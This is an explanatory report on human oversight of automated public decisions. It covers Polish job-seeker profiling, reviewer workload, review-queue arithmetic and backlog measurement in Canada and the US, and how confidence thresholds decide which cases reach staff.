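Researchers have paid less attention to the setting in which officials review decisions than to reviewers' cognitive limits. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) tries to correct this in *How Context Matters*, an article in the *Journal of European Social Policy*. Her mixed-methods study of Poland's profiling of job seekers identifies four types of factors that shape how welfare staff oversee automated systems, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. A study of one system in one country cannot show how much each type matters elsewhere, but it does show how several of them can work together.

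### Profiling job seekers in Poland

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska examined the system in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, using ministry documents and interviews with staff and job seekers.

The software used 24 questions. It took the answers to eight of them, such as age, sex and education, from existing records. A client counsellor, the official responsible for helping the job seeker into work, asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked answers from a fixed list. The ministry advised counsellors not to let job seekers see the list, in case they gave false answers to get a better result. The software then converted the answers into points and assigned the job seeker a profile.

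People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile I had fewer options, although these included attractive ones such as a subsidy to start a business. Profile III excluded people from the regular programmes, and the alternatives hardly existed in practice. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

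There was no procedure for appealing against a profile, so the counsellor's power to change it was very important. In the ministry's early figures, counsellors had changed only 0.58% of profiles. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, so many of them knew how. Later figures were higher but still below 4%.

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, counsellors were reluctant to change profiles partly because they had to type a justification each time, which took time. They also feared ministry checks, and a green warning in the software reinforced this fear.

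The counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each client counsellor, and the ratio was higher in some offices. The reform gave staff this new duty without easing the shortage, and at first they had to profile everyone already registered as well as newcomers. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, which left about 20 seconds for each question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Spending even two minutes typing a justification would have made the average interview more than a third longer.

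(Caseload figures need care. In the same year, the OECD counted 863 clients for each career counsellor, a different group of specialists, and 95 for each employee of a labour office. An agency can make its staff look nine times busier by choosing who to count.)

Some counsellors used their judgement earlier in the process instead. The question about obstacles to work had 22 possible answers, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought the lack of an address was the real problem. Some made sure that the person ended up in profile III, whatever the score. Counsellors also skipped questions if they believed they already knew the answer.

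Some staff were steering the software, so an agency that saw only the 0.58% would wrongly conclude that its staff had almost always agreed with it. These workarounds may have helped some people, but a homeless person placed in profile III lost access to most support and could not correct an answer she never saw. The ministry also did not learn from these forms that an option was missing, because someone had ticked a different one.

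In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and they attribute this partly to policy and organisational factors. A 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, reported in Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), also found dissatisfaction with profiling. In that survey, 44.6% of the offices said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. To a manager reading the records, the counsellors' reluctance would look like automation bias, but training them to be more sceptical would have done little because they were sceptical already.

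The evidence cannot separate the effects of workload and surveillance, because every counsellor experienced both. It also cannot show how many of the unchanged profiles were wrong. The ministry had tuned the formula to divide people into profiles in set proportions, not to predict who would find work, so there were no correct profiles to compare them with.

Funding added to the pressure, because job centres that placed more people in work received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. Flaszyńska writes that this steered staff towards "easier" clients, and that poorly paid employees often regarded the bonus as an extra month's salary. These staff were choosing whom to help rather than which file to review, but the same temptation leads caseworkers to pick simple cases.

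In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found some of the rules on profiling unconstitutional, and profiling ended in June 2019. By then, according to Flaszyńska, it had become routine. The job centres kept a revised version of the questionnaire as an optional aid to conversation.

### Full-time reviewers or mixed roles

One way to avoid divided attention is to give reviewers no other duties. The EDPS checklist of May 2026 goes partway, proposing that officials do no other tasks while they are overseeing the system. It also proposes a maximum workload for each shift, without giving a figure, and compulsory "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The checklist is not a test of legal compliance.

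The invented agency could do the same total work with six full-time reviewers, each reviewing for about 27 hours a week, instead of its 30 part-time ones.

| | 30 caseworkers with mixed roles | Six full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per person each week | 27 | 133 |
| Wrong decisions each person sees in a week | 4 or 5 | 23 |
| Errors per person in a test with 100 seeded errors | 3 | 17 |
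| Capacity lost if one person is absent | 3% | 17% |

The full-time reviewers don't have to answer the telephone while they review files. They see five times as many errors, so they learn faster which mistakes the software tends to make and have more reason to keep looking. The agency can also roughly estimate each reviewer's accuracy, although even 17 seeded errors are too few for a reliable ranking. Because these reviewers have no other duties, nobody can quietly shift their review hours to other work.

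Full-time reviewers read 133 files a week, and most of the decisions in them are right, so boredom is a serious risk. They also gradually lose touch with casework. An official who interviews claimants knows that a local employer always sends its payslips late, or that people misread question nine on the form. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in her 1983 paper that operators lose skills they no longer use, and a caseworker who has not decided a claim herself for three years may find it harder to see what the software got wrong.

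Mixed roles maintain that knowledge at no extra expense. They also save money because the agency needs no separate unit with its own manager, and caseworkers can do reviews when other work is slow. But some of the saving is false. If reviews add nothing to the budget only because nobody counted the time caseworkers spent on them, the agency has hidden the expense or passed it on to claimants and staff.

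Full-time reviewers do not guarantee good review either. The attorneys at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had the skill and no competing duties, but their reviews had no appreciable effect, probably because the Board wanted a high accuracy rate. In Poland, combining review with other duties failed under different pressures. So whether reviewers have other duties matters less than whether they have enough time and can disagree without being penalized.

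The checklist does not require a permanent unit. Its rule against other tasks applies only while officials are doing oversight, and it also recommends rotating them across tasks. A caseworker could satisfy both points by reviewing without interruption in the morning and interviewing claimants in the afternoon, while a reviewer who did nothing else for years would not meet the recommendation on rotation.

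### Protected hours and rotation

For most agencies, protected hours are the easiest compromise. The hypothetical agency could give each caseworker two fixed review sessions a week, during which colleagues take her calls and nobody books interviews for her. She would return to review twice a week instead of about 27 times. At a minute per return, this would save some 12 hours a week across the office, so the same 800 reviews would take about 148 hours, which five protected hours per caseworker would just cover.

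In this example, the other duties needed 1.5 of the six hours and now get back only one, so 15 hours of interviews and calls still go undone each week. With protected hours, the agency has to decide openly which work to leave undone, rather than leaving each caseworker to decide for herself at the end of a bad day. A manager may dislike this, but it is a large part of the arrangement's value.

Protected review sessions are most likely to be cancelled in the week after a public holiday, when there are the most reviews to do. The agency should therefore record cancelled sessions and require someone senior to approve each cancellation. Outside these sessions, a caseworker may need to take a call from a claimant about a case she reviewed earlier, so the plan should include a few minutes for follow-up.

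A workload quota should be based on measured review times. If a session lasts two and a half hours and a review takes 11 minutes, a caseworker can properly review at most 13 cases. Managers should not treat this maximum as a target, since a caseworker who finishes nine difficult cases has not underperformed. A quota also doesn't add capacity, so cases above it have to wait or go to someone else. If an agency sets a quota without deciding which, staff will soon start making exceptions to it.

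A more ambitious option is to rotate caseworkers through a full-time review unit. Six of the 30 caseworkers could review for three months and then return to ordinary casework, so that everyone had a turn within 15 months. Reviewers could give the work their full attention and would have recent experience of claims. They would also return to their teams knowing which mistakes the software makes. However, six caseloads would change hands every quarter, and six people would need training. Someone returning to the unit after a year may have to learn a different version of the software.

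If the agency can't tolerate that much disruption, it could keep two experienced reviewers in the unit permanently and rotate the other four. The permanent members would remember earlier faults and train newcomers. The invented agency should probably start with protected hours, which it can introduce within a few weeks, and compare the catch rate before and after. It should consider a rotating unit only if caseworkers still miss many errors that they find when they aren't rushed.

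### Counting review as work

A protected session achieves little if the caseworker still has to meet her old targets. Suppose she works 37 hours a week and has a target of 40 claims. If review takes 5.3 of those hours, her target should fall to about 34. Otherwise each careful review takes time from the claims her manager counts and gives her no credit for the review. Polish bonuses and the volume targets behind Australia's Robodebt both show that officials quickly learn which work matters to their employer.

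Giving review its own target, the obvious remedy, can easily make things worse. A target for the number of reviews rewards fast approval. A minimum number of overrides rewards unnecessary changes, while a maximum rewards leaving errors uncorrected. The EDPS checklist suggests indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and calls for the organisation's own performance measures to include the effect of oversight on the quality of decisions. It is sensible to use these indicators for the organisation as a whole. For individual caseworkers, it is safer to give credit for the hours they spend on review. The agency can then use seeded cases and blind second reviews to judge the quality of review across the whole office.

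Writing justifications also adds to the workload. If only overrides require a justification and each takes four minutes to write, the caseworkers' 104 weekly overrides add about seven hours of work that they would avoid by agreeing. A short list of common reasons, with space for one fact from the file, would reduce this extra time while still recording why they overrode.

The budget has to include all of this review time. At 160 hours a week, the hypothetical agency's reviews take about 8,300 hours a year. If a full-time official works 1,500 hours a year after leave and training, the reviews require about five and a half posts. A business case for the software that omits these posts overstates the savings by about five and a half salaries.

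There is little public evidence on how often agencies make this mistake. In an editorial on human participation in automated decisions, Wagner (2025) still asks, among other questions, whether reviewers get enough time. Poland remains one of the clearest examples because the ministry recorded both the new duty and the minutes staff had for it. An agency could produce better evidence with little effort by publishing three figures each year: the review hours it planned, the hours staff spent, and the number of reviews they completed. If the hours fall while the number of reviews stays the same, someone should check what caseworkers have stopped doing.

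## How a review queue forms and how to measure it

A queue forms when caseworkers lose review time to other duties and refuse to rush the reviews. Its growth is easy to calculate, so an agency can usually see it coming weeks before claimants complain. But many agencies measure their queues badly, and some common figures improve while waits get longer.

### Arrivals, capacity and open cases

Arrivals are the cases that reach reviewers in a given period. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a paper on software that refers uncertain cases to people, calculates arrivals by multiplying the total number of cases by the referral rate. The invented agency makes 4,000 decisions a week and refers 20% of them, so it has 800 arrivals a week.

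Review capacity is the number of cases reviewers can examine properly in the same period. With six hours each for review, the agency's 30 caseworkers can review 900 cases a week. Utilisation is arrivals divided by capacity, here 800 ÷ 900, or 89%.

An open case is one that has gone to review and has no decision yet. Its queue age is the time since its referral, and the backlog is only the open cases older than the agency's time limit. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, similarly separates its "inventory", which is every application without a final decision, from its backlog, which is the part that has waited longer than the service standard (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence*, 2023). In the United States, a veteran's disability claim enters the backlog when it is 126 days old, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector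 general (VA OIG, 2024).

People often confuse the number of open applications with the backlog, which includes only the late ones. *IRCC's total application backlog drops to lowest level since July 2025* (Minks, 2026) reports that IRCC had 2,153,900 open applications at the end of April 2026, of which 922,700 were backlog. At one point it describes all 1,038,100 open permanent residence applications as backlog, although only 557,700 were late.

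An agency that receives 800 cases a week will always have some open cases. A few hundred recent ones are normal, but fifty that have waited three months are a cause for alarm. If the backlog is counted as cases past the time limit, extending the limit reduces the backlog immediately but not the number of people waiting.

### How the agency's queue grows

The number of open cases changes each week by a simple rule:

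open cases next week = open cases now + arrivals − cases decided

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for capping the work that reaches human reviewers, applies this rule to hours of review time instead of cases. Using hours is safer when cases differ in difficulty. If the agency's average review took 14 minutes instead of 12, the same 800 cases would need 187 hours, and the queue would grow even though arrivals had not changed.

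Suppose the agency has 400 open cases, a time limit of two weeks, and a rule that caseworkers take the oldest case first. Other duties then cut each caseworker's review time to 4.5 hours a week. Capacity falls to 675 cases a week, so the number of open cases rises by 125 a week and reaches 1,400 after eight weeks.

| Weeks of reduced hours | Open cases | Age of the oldest | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
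| 0 | 400 | 0.5 weeks | 0 |
| 4 | 900 | 1.1 weeks | 0 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 1.8 weeks | 0 |
| 12 | 1,900 | 2.4 weeks | 300 |
| 16 | 2,400 | 3.0 weeks | 800 |

A case that arrives after eight weeks has 1,400 others ahead of it and will wait just over two weeks. A manager who watches only the backlog sees nothing wrong at that point, because the first late cases don't appear until the tenth week. Utilisation rises to 119% in the first week. Restoring the six hours would stop the queue from growing, but the extra cases would still be waiting.

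Poor reviews can also lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI output and later has to repair the errors it missed. The invented agency's caseworkers miss about 56 errors a week. If half of these came back as complaints that took half an hour each, the caseworkers would have another 14 hours of work. Their total would rise to 174 hours, close to their capacity of 180, with the same 800 referrals.

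In the same model, reviewers with a long queue rationally check fewer outputs and spend less effort on each one, so reviews may be hurried even when the queue is stable.

### Little's law

Little's law connects the number of open cases to the time people wait:

average open cases = arrival rate × average time from referral to decision

If an agency receives 800 cases a week and each stays open for half a week on average, it will have an average of 400 open cases. An agency that knows two of these quantities can calculate the third, which is useful if it counts its open cases but doesn't record how long each one took.

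The law is named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. Over the agency's five-day working week, 400 open cases accumulate 2,000 days of waiting. Dividing that total by five days gives the average number of open cases, 400, and dividing it by the 800 cases that arrived gives the average wait, two and a half days. Both averages come from the same total because an item in a queue can be counted and is also accumulating waiting time (Little, 2011, *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*).

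The law holds for any number of reviewers and any order of cases, so the same average wait could mean that everyone waits two and a half days or that most people wait one day and a few wait a month.

Little's law requires all three quantities to cover the same cases, from the same starting point to the same end. The queue must also be roughly steady over the period. Otherwise the result is distorted by what *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) calls "end effects", because some cases had already waited before the period began and others will go on waiting after it ends. These effects vanish if the queue is empty at the start and end of the period, as in a supermarket that closes at night, but a benefits office rarely has an empty queue. They become negligible over a long and steady period. For shorter periods, *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* (2013) recommends giving a confidence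 interval with the estimate.

IRCC's published figures can be used to estimate how long an application takes. They cover whole applications rather than reviews of automated actions, but the arithmetic is the same. Open visitor visa applications fell from 337,365 at the end of May 2026 (Minks, 2026, *IRCC’s application inventory exceeded 1.5 million in May 2026, department data shows*) to 327,980 at the end of July (IRCC, 2026, *Key numbers on Canadian immigration*). The department finalised 456,370 in those two months, so about 447,000 must have arrived, or about 7,300 a day. Dividing the average of about 333,000 open applications by that daily rate gives around 45 days per application. This is a rough estimate because it relies on only two counts of a queue that may have varied in between.

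The same method fails for certificates that prove Canadian citizenship, because Little's law cannot give a reliable average wait when the queue is so far from steady. Open applications rose from 82,020 to 121,800 over the same two months, while the department issued only 5,460 certificates. At that pace, clearing the open applications alone would take nearly four years, though the department may well speed up and warns that its data are approximate.

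### Why small specialist queues are fragile

A queue can also form when a reviewer has enough time on average, because cases arrive irregularly. Suppose one specialist reviews all self-employment cases and can do five a day. If she runs out of cases on a quiet morning, she can't save the spare hour for Thursday, when eight arrive at once.

The simplest formula for a random queue gives the average time from referral to decision, including the review itself:

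W = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals a day | Utilisation | Average time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | half a day |
| 4 | 80% | 1 day |
| 4.5 | 90% | 2 days |
| 4.9 | 98% | 10 days |

An increase from 4.5 to 4.9 cases a day is only two more cases a week, but it makes the average wait five times as long because the specialist has less spare capacity to clear a backlog. If she is sick for one day, about five cases build up. At 4.9 arrivals a day, she can clear only 0.1 extra cases a day and needs about 49 working days to catch up, compared with nine at 4.5 arrivals a day.

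The formula assumes that one reviewer is always available, that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate below the reviewer's capacity, and that no cases are withdrawn. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. The result is a long-run average. At 4.9 arrivals a day, a queue that started empty would need years of unchanged conditions for the average wait to settle near ten days.

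Few offices meet all these assumptions. Software that refers cases in nightly batches makes arrivals less regular, and a specialist who also conducts interviews isn't always available. Both lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula that allows for other patterns of review time:

wait before review = [utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × average review time

Here c measures how much review times vary, and is their standard deviation divided by their average. In the exponential case c is 1. With 4.5 arrivals a day, the specialist's cases then take two days in total, made up of a 1.8-day wait and a 0.2-day review. The total would be 1.1 days if every review took exactly the same time, and 4.7 days if the standard deviation were twice the average.

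A tool that speeds up the average review can therefore lengthen the queue. Suppose the specialist receives three cases a day and gets software that cuts her average review time by 10% but makes a few cases take much longer, so c² rises from 1 to 3. The average wait before review increases from 0.3 to 0.42 days. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the "variance wedge". The effect matters most when the team has plenty of spare time, because an overloaded team gains more from a faster average.

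An agency can make specialist review less vulnerable to delays by having specialists share a queue. If two such specialists have separate queues and each receives 4.5 cases a day, a case takes two days on average. If they share one queue, the average falls to about one day with the same staff and workload, because neither specialist is idle while a case is waiting.

### Why large teams usually wait for a different reason

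In a large team that shares one queue, random variation mostly evens out. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives the standard formula for several reviewers. The average wait before review equals the chance that a new case has to wait, divided by spare capacity. The invented agency normally has spare capacity of 100 cases a week, so even if every case had to wait, the average wait would be one hundredth of a week, or about 22 minutes of a 37-hour working week.

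In practice cases will wait a day or two longer than that, since caseworkers review only at certain times and a file may arrive just after a session. If the average wait in a large pooled team reaches two weeks, managers should look for a sustained shortfall in capacity, due to lost review hours, slower reviews or more referrals, for example, rather than put it down to chance.

Pooling gives no protection against a shock that affects the whole team. If a faulty update doubled referrals to 1,600 for one week, 700 extra cases would remain, and the agency would need seven normal weeks to work through them.

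The agency also loses much of the benefit of pooling if it divides cases among individual caseworkers as soon as they arrive. Each caseworker would then receive about 27 cases a week and have capacity for 30, and the simple formula gives an average wait of 0.3 weeks, or one and a half working days. It is better to keep one queue and give the next case to whoever is free.

### Measures of waiting time

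The most common measure is the average time that closed cases took, which leaves out everyone still waiting. If caseworkers finish simple files in two days and never touch the complicated ones, the average stays at two days no matter how many complicated files build up.

This happened on a large scale in Canada. The auditor found that IRCC reduced the number of late applications in its economic and family programmes in 2022, and that most processing times improved. But the average age of the backlog increased in every programme the auditor examined. For spouses and partners already in Canada, it rose from 27 months to 47. IRCC had finalised many newer applications before older ones, partly under pressure to meet yearly admission targets. In family immigration, it finalised more than 21,000 applications within six months of receiving them, while at least 25,000 older ones were still open at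 the end of the year.

IRCC also based its published waiting times on applications finalised in the previous six months, without considering how many people were in the queue. When a queue is growing, such figures understate the wait for new cases. In the invented agency, cases closed during the eight weeks of reduced hours took 5.6 working days on average, but a case that arrives at the end of those weeks will take more than ten. According to IRCC's *PACP* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, IRCC has since added an estimate of future waiting times, and applicants can check how many people are ahead of them.

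The median is the time within which half of cases finish, and the 90th percentile is the time within which 90% do. Suppose 80 out of 100 reviews take two days and the other 20 take 30. The median is two days, the average is 7.6, and the 90th percentile is 30. Only the 90th percentile shows how long the slower cases take. It still doesn't show how long the slowest tenth take, which in the invented agency means 80 people a week. If the agency calculates it from closed cases alone, it also leaves out cases still waiting for review, as an average of closed cases does.

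To keep quick decisions on easy cases from hiding slow ones, an agency can follow everyone who enters review in a particular week. It then reports what share of them had a decision after 5, 10 and 20 working days, counting open cases as undecided. The full results take a month.

The age of the oldest open case helps an agency find lost files. The Canadian auditor examined nearly 6,000 applications and found 57 assigned to the codes of former employees, which had been delayed by 4 to 22 months. But this measure depends on a single case, so it can fall from 90 days to 20 when a caseworker closes one file. The oldest case may also be open for a good reason, such as the claimant being in hospital. The agency should also report the number of cases over the time limit.

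### Who waits, and for whom

An average for the whole agency may hide a long wait for one group of people. In 2021 IRCC introduced a tool that automatically approved the eligibility of some applications from spouses and partners and sent the rest to an officer for manual assessment. Officers made the final decision in both cases. The auditor compared the two routes.

| | Automatic pass | Manual assessment |
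|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
| Applications finalised | 67% | 51% |
| Applications left behind | 33% | 49% |

If the averages cover only finalised applications, the true gap is probably wider than 1.8 months, because nearly half of the manual group had no final decision. The tool sent almost all Haitian applicants to manual assessment, and they waited twice as long for a decision. The department had planned to move staff to the manual cases so that both groups would wait about equally long, but it did not provide enough staff or monitor the result. The auditor noted that some of these cases may have been more complex, but the department had not examined whether they were.

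A high referral rate for one group can be fair, because review may protect its members from wrong automated decisions. A low rate can be worse if the software assigns high confidence to its mistakes about them. The agency should compare each group's referral rate with its waiting time and with the error rate among unreviewed decisions. A few cases can change the rates considerably in small groups, so monthly differences may mean little.

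Open cases per qualified reviewer measures how work is distributed. In 2022, IRCC's office in Dar es Salaam had about as many staff as its office in Rome but five times the assigned workload. The department did not know whether its offices had enough resources for the work it assigned them.

The number of open cases per caseworker can mislead because it counts people rather than the hours they have for review. After eight weeks of reduced hours, the invented agency has about 47 open cases per caseworker, which sounds manageable but doesn't show how many weeks of work are waiting. Caseworkers can review 675 cases a week, so the 1,400 open cases amount to just over two weeks of work, which is easier to interpret. The agency also needs a separate figure for each specialism, since a case that only one caseworker is qualified to review must wait for that person even if the other 29 are available.

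### Reversals and withdrawals

The reversal rate, which is the same as the override rate, is even harder to interpret when there is a queue. If caseworkers postpone difficult cases, the rate covers mostly easy ones and may fall even though many errors remain in the queue.

Withdrawals make a queue grow more slowly even though the agency reviews no more cases. If 40 claimants a week dropped their claims during the invented agency's shortage, open cases would rise by 85 a week instead of 125. Some of those claimants would have found work, but others might have stopped answering letters after weeks without money. An agency that records both groups as closed cases cannot tell them apart. IRCC, for example, counts withdrawn applications as finalised.

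An agency causes a similar distortion if it treats people who come back with the same problem as new cases. The queue age restarts at zero each time, so someone who has waited three months in total may appear as three people who waited one month each.

### What Canada publishes

IRCC publishes more about its queues than many agencies do, but the new page it introduced in July 2026 no longer shows what proportion of open applications is within the service standards. Its old monthly update gave both the number of open applications and the backlog, which rose from 901,700 in July 2025 to 1,014,700 in December and then fell to 922,700 in April 2026.

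It also changed the categories. The new total for the end of May was 1,517,770, about 636,000 lower than the old total a month earlier. Most of the difference may come from the change in what the department counts, so comparing the two totals could greatly overstate any improvement. An agency that changes a definition should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for several months.

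IRCC's new page usefully separates permanent residence applications that staff are processing from those waiting for a place under the yearly immigration limits. At the end of July, 22% of open economic applications were waiting for a place, and more officers would not have helped those applicants. A benefits agency could similarly separate cases that wait for a reviewer from cases that wait for a document. But the page has no separate figures for applications that software sent to an officer, so the public cannot see whether that route is slower.

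### Late claims missing from a US backlog

In 2010 the US Secretary of Veterans Affairs set a goal of eliminating the backlog of disability claims in 2015. The Veterans Benefits Administration later reported that late claims fell from 611,000 in March 2013 to 71,690 in September 2016. VA OIG's *Review of Accuracy of Reported Pending Disability Claims Backlog Statistics* (2018) found that the reported figures left out many late claims.

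The administration counted only claims with certain work codes. From October 2015 to March 2016, it completed about 63,600 claims under other codes that also needed a disability rating and had taken more than 125 days. Its reported figure therefore covered only about 79% of the late claims it completed. The officials the inspector general interviewed could not explain who had chosen the codes or why.

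Staff gave priority to the claims included in the count, so the choice of codes also affected how long veterans waited. In May 2018, the counted claims had been pending for about 90 days on average, while the averages in the other categories ranged from 142 to 265 days.

Other claims were missing from the official count because they had the wrong codes. One had waited 1,329 days before staff gave it a code that put it in the count. At the office in Montgomery, Alabama, staff requested medical examinations for some old claims under a different code. They opened the official claim only when they could complete it the same day, so it never appeared in the count of pending work. A supervisor had written in an email that these cases could not be on the next business day's inventory report, but later said that staff may have misinterpreted it. The inspector general could not determine how many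 late claims were missing from the backlog on any given date.

An agency can guard against some of this by checking that open cases at the start of the week, plus arrivals, minus cases closed, equal open cases at the end. If the invented agency starts with 400, receives 800 and closes 675, it should have 525. If its report shows 480, it has to account for the other 45. The agency should also measure each case's age from the first referral, even if the file's code later changes. Neither measure finds cases that the agency never recorded as arrivals, as in Montgomery, so an outsider should occasionally compare the queue with the software's log of referrals.

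### A proposed dashboard and trial audit

In *The human-review queue is the next digital divide* (GovInsider, 2026), do Nascimento argues that every public AI pilot that refers cases to people should have a dashboard for the review queue from its first day. He is a mathematics educator and AI specialist, and the dashboard is his own proposal, not an official standard. The table applies his six measures to the invented agency after eight weeks of reduced hours.

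| Measure | What it covers | The invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | Share of cases sent to a person, by case type, language, region and, where lawful, equality characteristics | 20% overall |
| Time to first meaningful human action | Median, 90th percentile and age of the oldest case | Oldest case about nine working days |
| Reviewer capacity | Open cases per qualified reviewer, expected arrivals, cases completed, share waiting for a specialist | 47 open cases each; 800 arrivals and 675 completed a week |
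| Effects of waiting | Whether a benefit stops, a deadline runs or an application can expire | Depends on whether a safe hold applies |
| Reversal rate | How often reviewers change the automated result | 13%, if the usual rate continues |
| Abandonment and repeat referral | People who withdraw, stop responding or return with the same problem | Unknown unless staff record why each case closed |

The dashboard's main strength is that it includes what happens to people while they wait, which ordinary queue statistics omit. Its main weakness is its measure of time to first action, because an agency could make a quick first enquiry and then leave the case for weeks. In Canada, the auditor found a similar problem, with officers often slow to request information even after they had opened a late application. An agency should therefore also measure the time to a decision.

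The article also proposes a 30-day "exception audit" before launch. The agency runs historical or shadow cases alongside its existing process and records daily referrals, reviewer capacity, median and 90th-percentile waits, the reversal rate and the age of the oldest case. It then sets a maximum time that a case may spend in the queue and decides in advance when it will add staff, refer fewer cases or pause the automation.

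The audit should give a good estimate of how many cases the software will refer and how long each review takes. It will predict waits less well, because caseworkers may set aside time for a trial that they won't have in an ordinary month. The audit also lasts only thirty days. In the invented agency, open cases more than double in the first four weeks of reduced hours, but none has passed the two-week limit, so an alarm based on queue age would not go off. The agency should add an alarm that goes off when arrivals exceed completed reviews for three weeks in a row. It would go off with 775 cases open, more than six weeks before the first case was late.

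## Which cases a person should see

The invented agency makes 4,000 automated decisions a week, and its caseworkers have 180 hours to review them. Giving every decision the usual 12 minutes would take 800 hours. *Flow-by-Flow* defines the coverage ratio as the time available divided by the time needed, which here is 22.5%. More than three-quarters of the decisions will therefore take effect without a proper review, however well the agency organises the work. The referral rule it chooses determines which decisions these are, and so which errors nobody will look for.

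### Four referral rules

| Rule | Cases an official sees | Errors no official sees |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | All of them | None, though hurried officials miss many |
| Refer low-confidence outputs | Those with the lowest confidence scores | Errors with high confidence scores |
| Refer by severity and reversibility | Those that could do serious or lasting harm | Errors in decisions that look minor |
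| Draw a random sample | A share picked by chance | Most errors of every kind |

If the agency's caseworkers reviewed every decision, they would have 2.7 minutes for each. Reading a file takes five minutes, so they would have to rely on the software's summary and would miss any error that shows up only in the documents. They would also record fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe, so a manager might conclude that the software had improved.

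Hiring enough staff for 800 hours of review would not necessarily help. With a 60% catch rate and a 3% false correction rate, caseworkers would correct 120 of the 200 wrong decisions but introduce 114 new errors. That would leave 194 errors a week, compared with 136 when they review only the 800 referred cases. Caseworkers may well make fewer false corrections in simple files, but reviewing everything would leave fewer errors only if the false correction rate fell below about 1.5%. The rule makes more sense for a small number of very serious decisions.

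Many programs attach a confidence score to each output, meant to show how likely it is to be right. Referring the lowest-scoring cases to officials finds errors efficiently if low scores do go with mistakes. But officials then never see the errors in high-scoring cases, such as those caused by a wrong date that is the same in every database. Software that follows fixed rules usually produces no score, so an agency that uses it has to rely on other warnings, such as conflicting records.

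An agency that refers cases by severity only needs to know what kind of decision the software has made. It might refer every proposal to stop a benefit and let small adjustments through. Officials then never see the small errors, which can add up. A rounding fault that costs 1,000 households 4 euros a week each takes 208,000 euros from them in a year.

An agency can also make some decisions easier to reverse, and so less urgent to review. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a research note for the German parliament by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes one way to do this. A tax office that cannot examine a return when it arrives may issue the assessment with a "review proviso", which lets the office cancel or change the assessment for as long as the proviso lasts. This works less well for benefits, because claimants have usually spent a provisional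 payment by the time the agency asks for it back.

A random sample gives every error the same chance of reaching an official, including errors nobody anticipated, so it is useful for finding errors that the other rules miss. It is inefficient as the main rule, because 800 random decisions would contain only about 40 of the 200 errors, while the agency's present referrals contain 140.

### Confidence thresholds in practice

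A threshold such as "refer anything below 0.99" can send very different numbers of cases to officials depending on how the agency has set up the software. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. The experiment used eight setups of the model, some of which, for instance, included examples in the instructions or asked the model to reason before answering. All eight were about equally accurate, agreeing with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions.

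Yorke then calculated the share of outputs that would go to a reviewer if the threshold were 0.99. It ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight setups.

| | Default setup | Setup with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs referred | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of outputs not referred | 83.6% | 68.7% |

In the default setup, the threshold was useful because the outputs that went through without review were much more accurate than the outputs as a whole. Even so, about a third of the labels that differed from the human coding would have gone through without review, and with step-by-step reasoning, nearly all of them would have.

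Yorke took the score from the probabilities the model gave to the topic codes at one point in its output. The score was not calibrated, so a score of 0.99 did not have to mean the model was right 99% of the time. When the model reasoned first, that point may have come before its final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in the answer at all. The experiment also covered only one task and one model, and no reviewers took part. It still shows that an agency can't copy a threshold from one setup to another without testing it, though it doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. If the invented agency's referral rate varied as widely as it did in the experiment, its caseworkers, who have capacity for 900 cases a week, could receive anything from 36 to 1,640.

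Another option is to run several setups and send a reviewer the cases where they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, this would have sent 24.3% of the questions to review. But on 191 questions, all eight setups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders'. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, since a question can fit two topics. Still, eight versions of one model are likely to share their mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

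The provincial council of Gipuzkoa, in Spain's Basque Country, uses its software's confidence in each classification to decide which documents staff should check. Staff used to classify about 100,000 registry entries a year by hand, which took 8,300 hours, or about five minutes each. Roughly 8% of the entries ended in errors or reassignments. Kum reports in *Spanish local body turns to AI* that a program called ERREKA has sorted entries into three confidence bands since October 2025. It sends high-confidence documents straight to a department. An official approves medium-confidence ones with a single click, and staff classify low-confidence ones by hand, as before.

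According to the council and its IT company, ERREKA classifies nearly 80% of entries automatically and is right 93.4% of the time overall. Before the launch, they ran it alongside the normal process for seven months, on more than 19,000 entries. The error rate seems slightly lower than it was with manual sorting.

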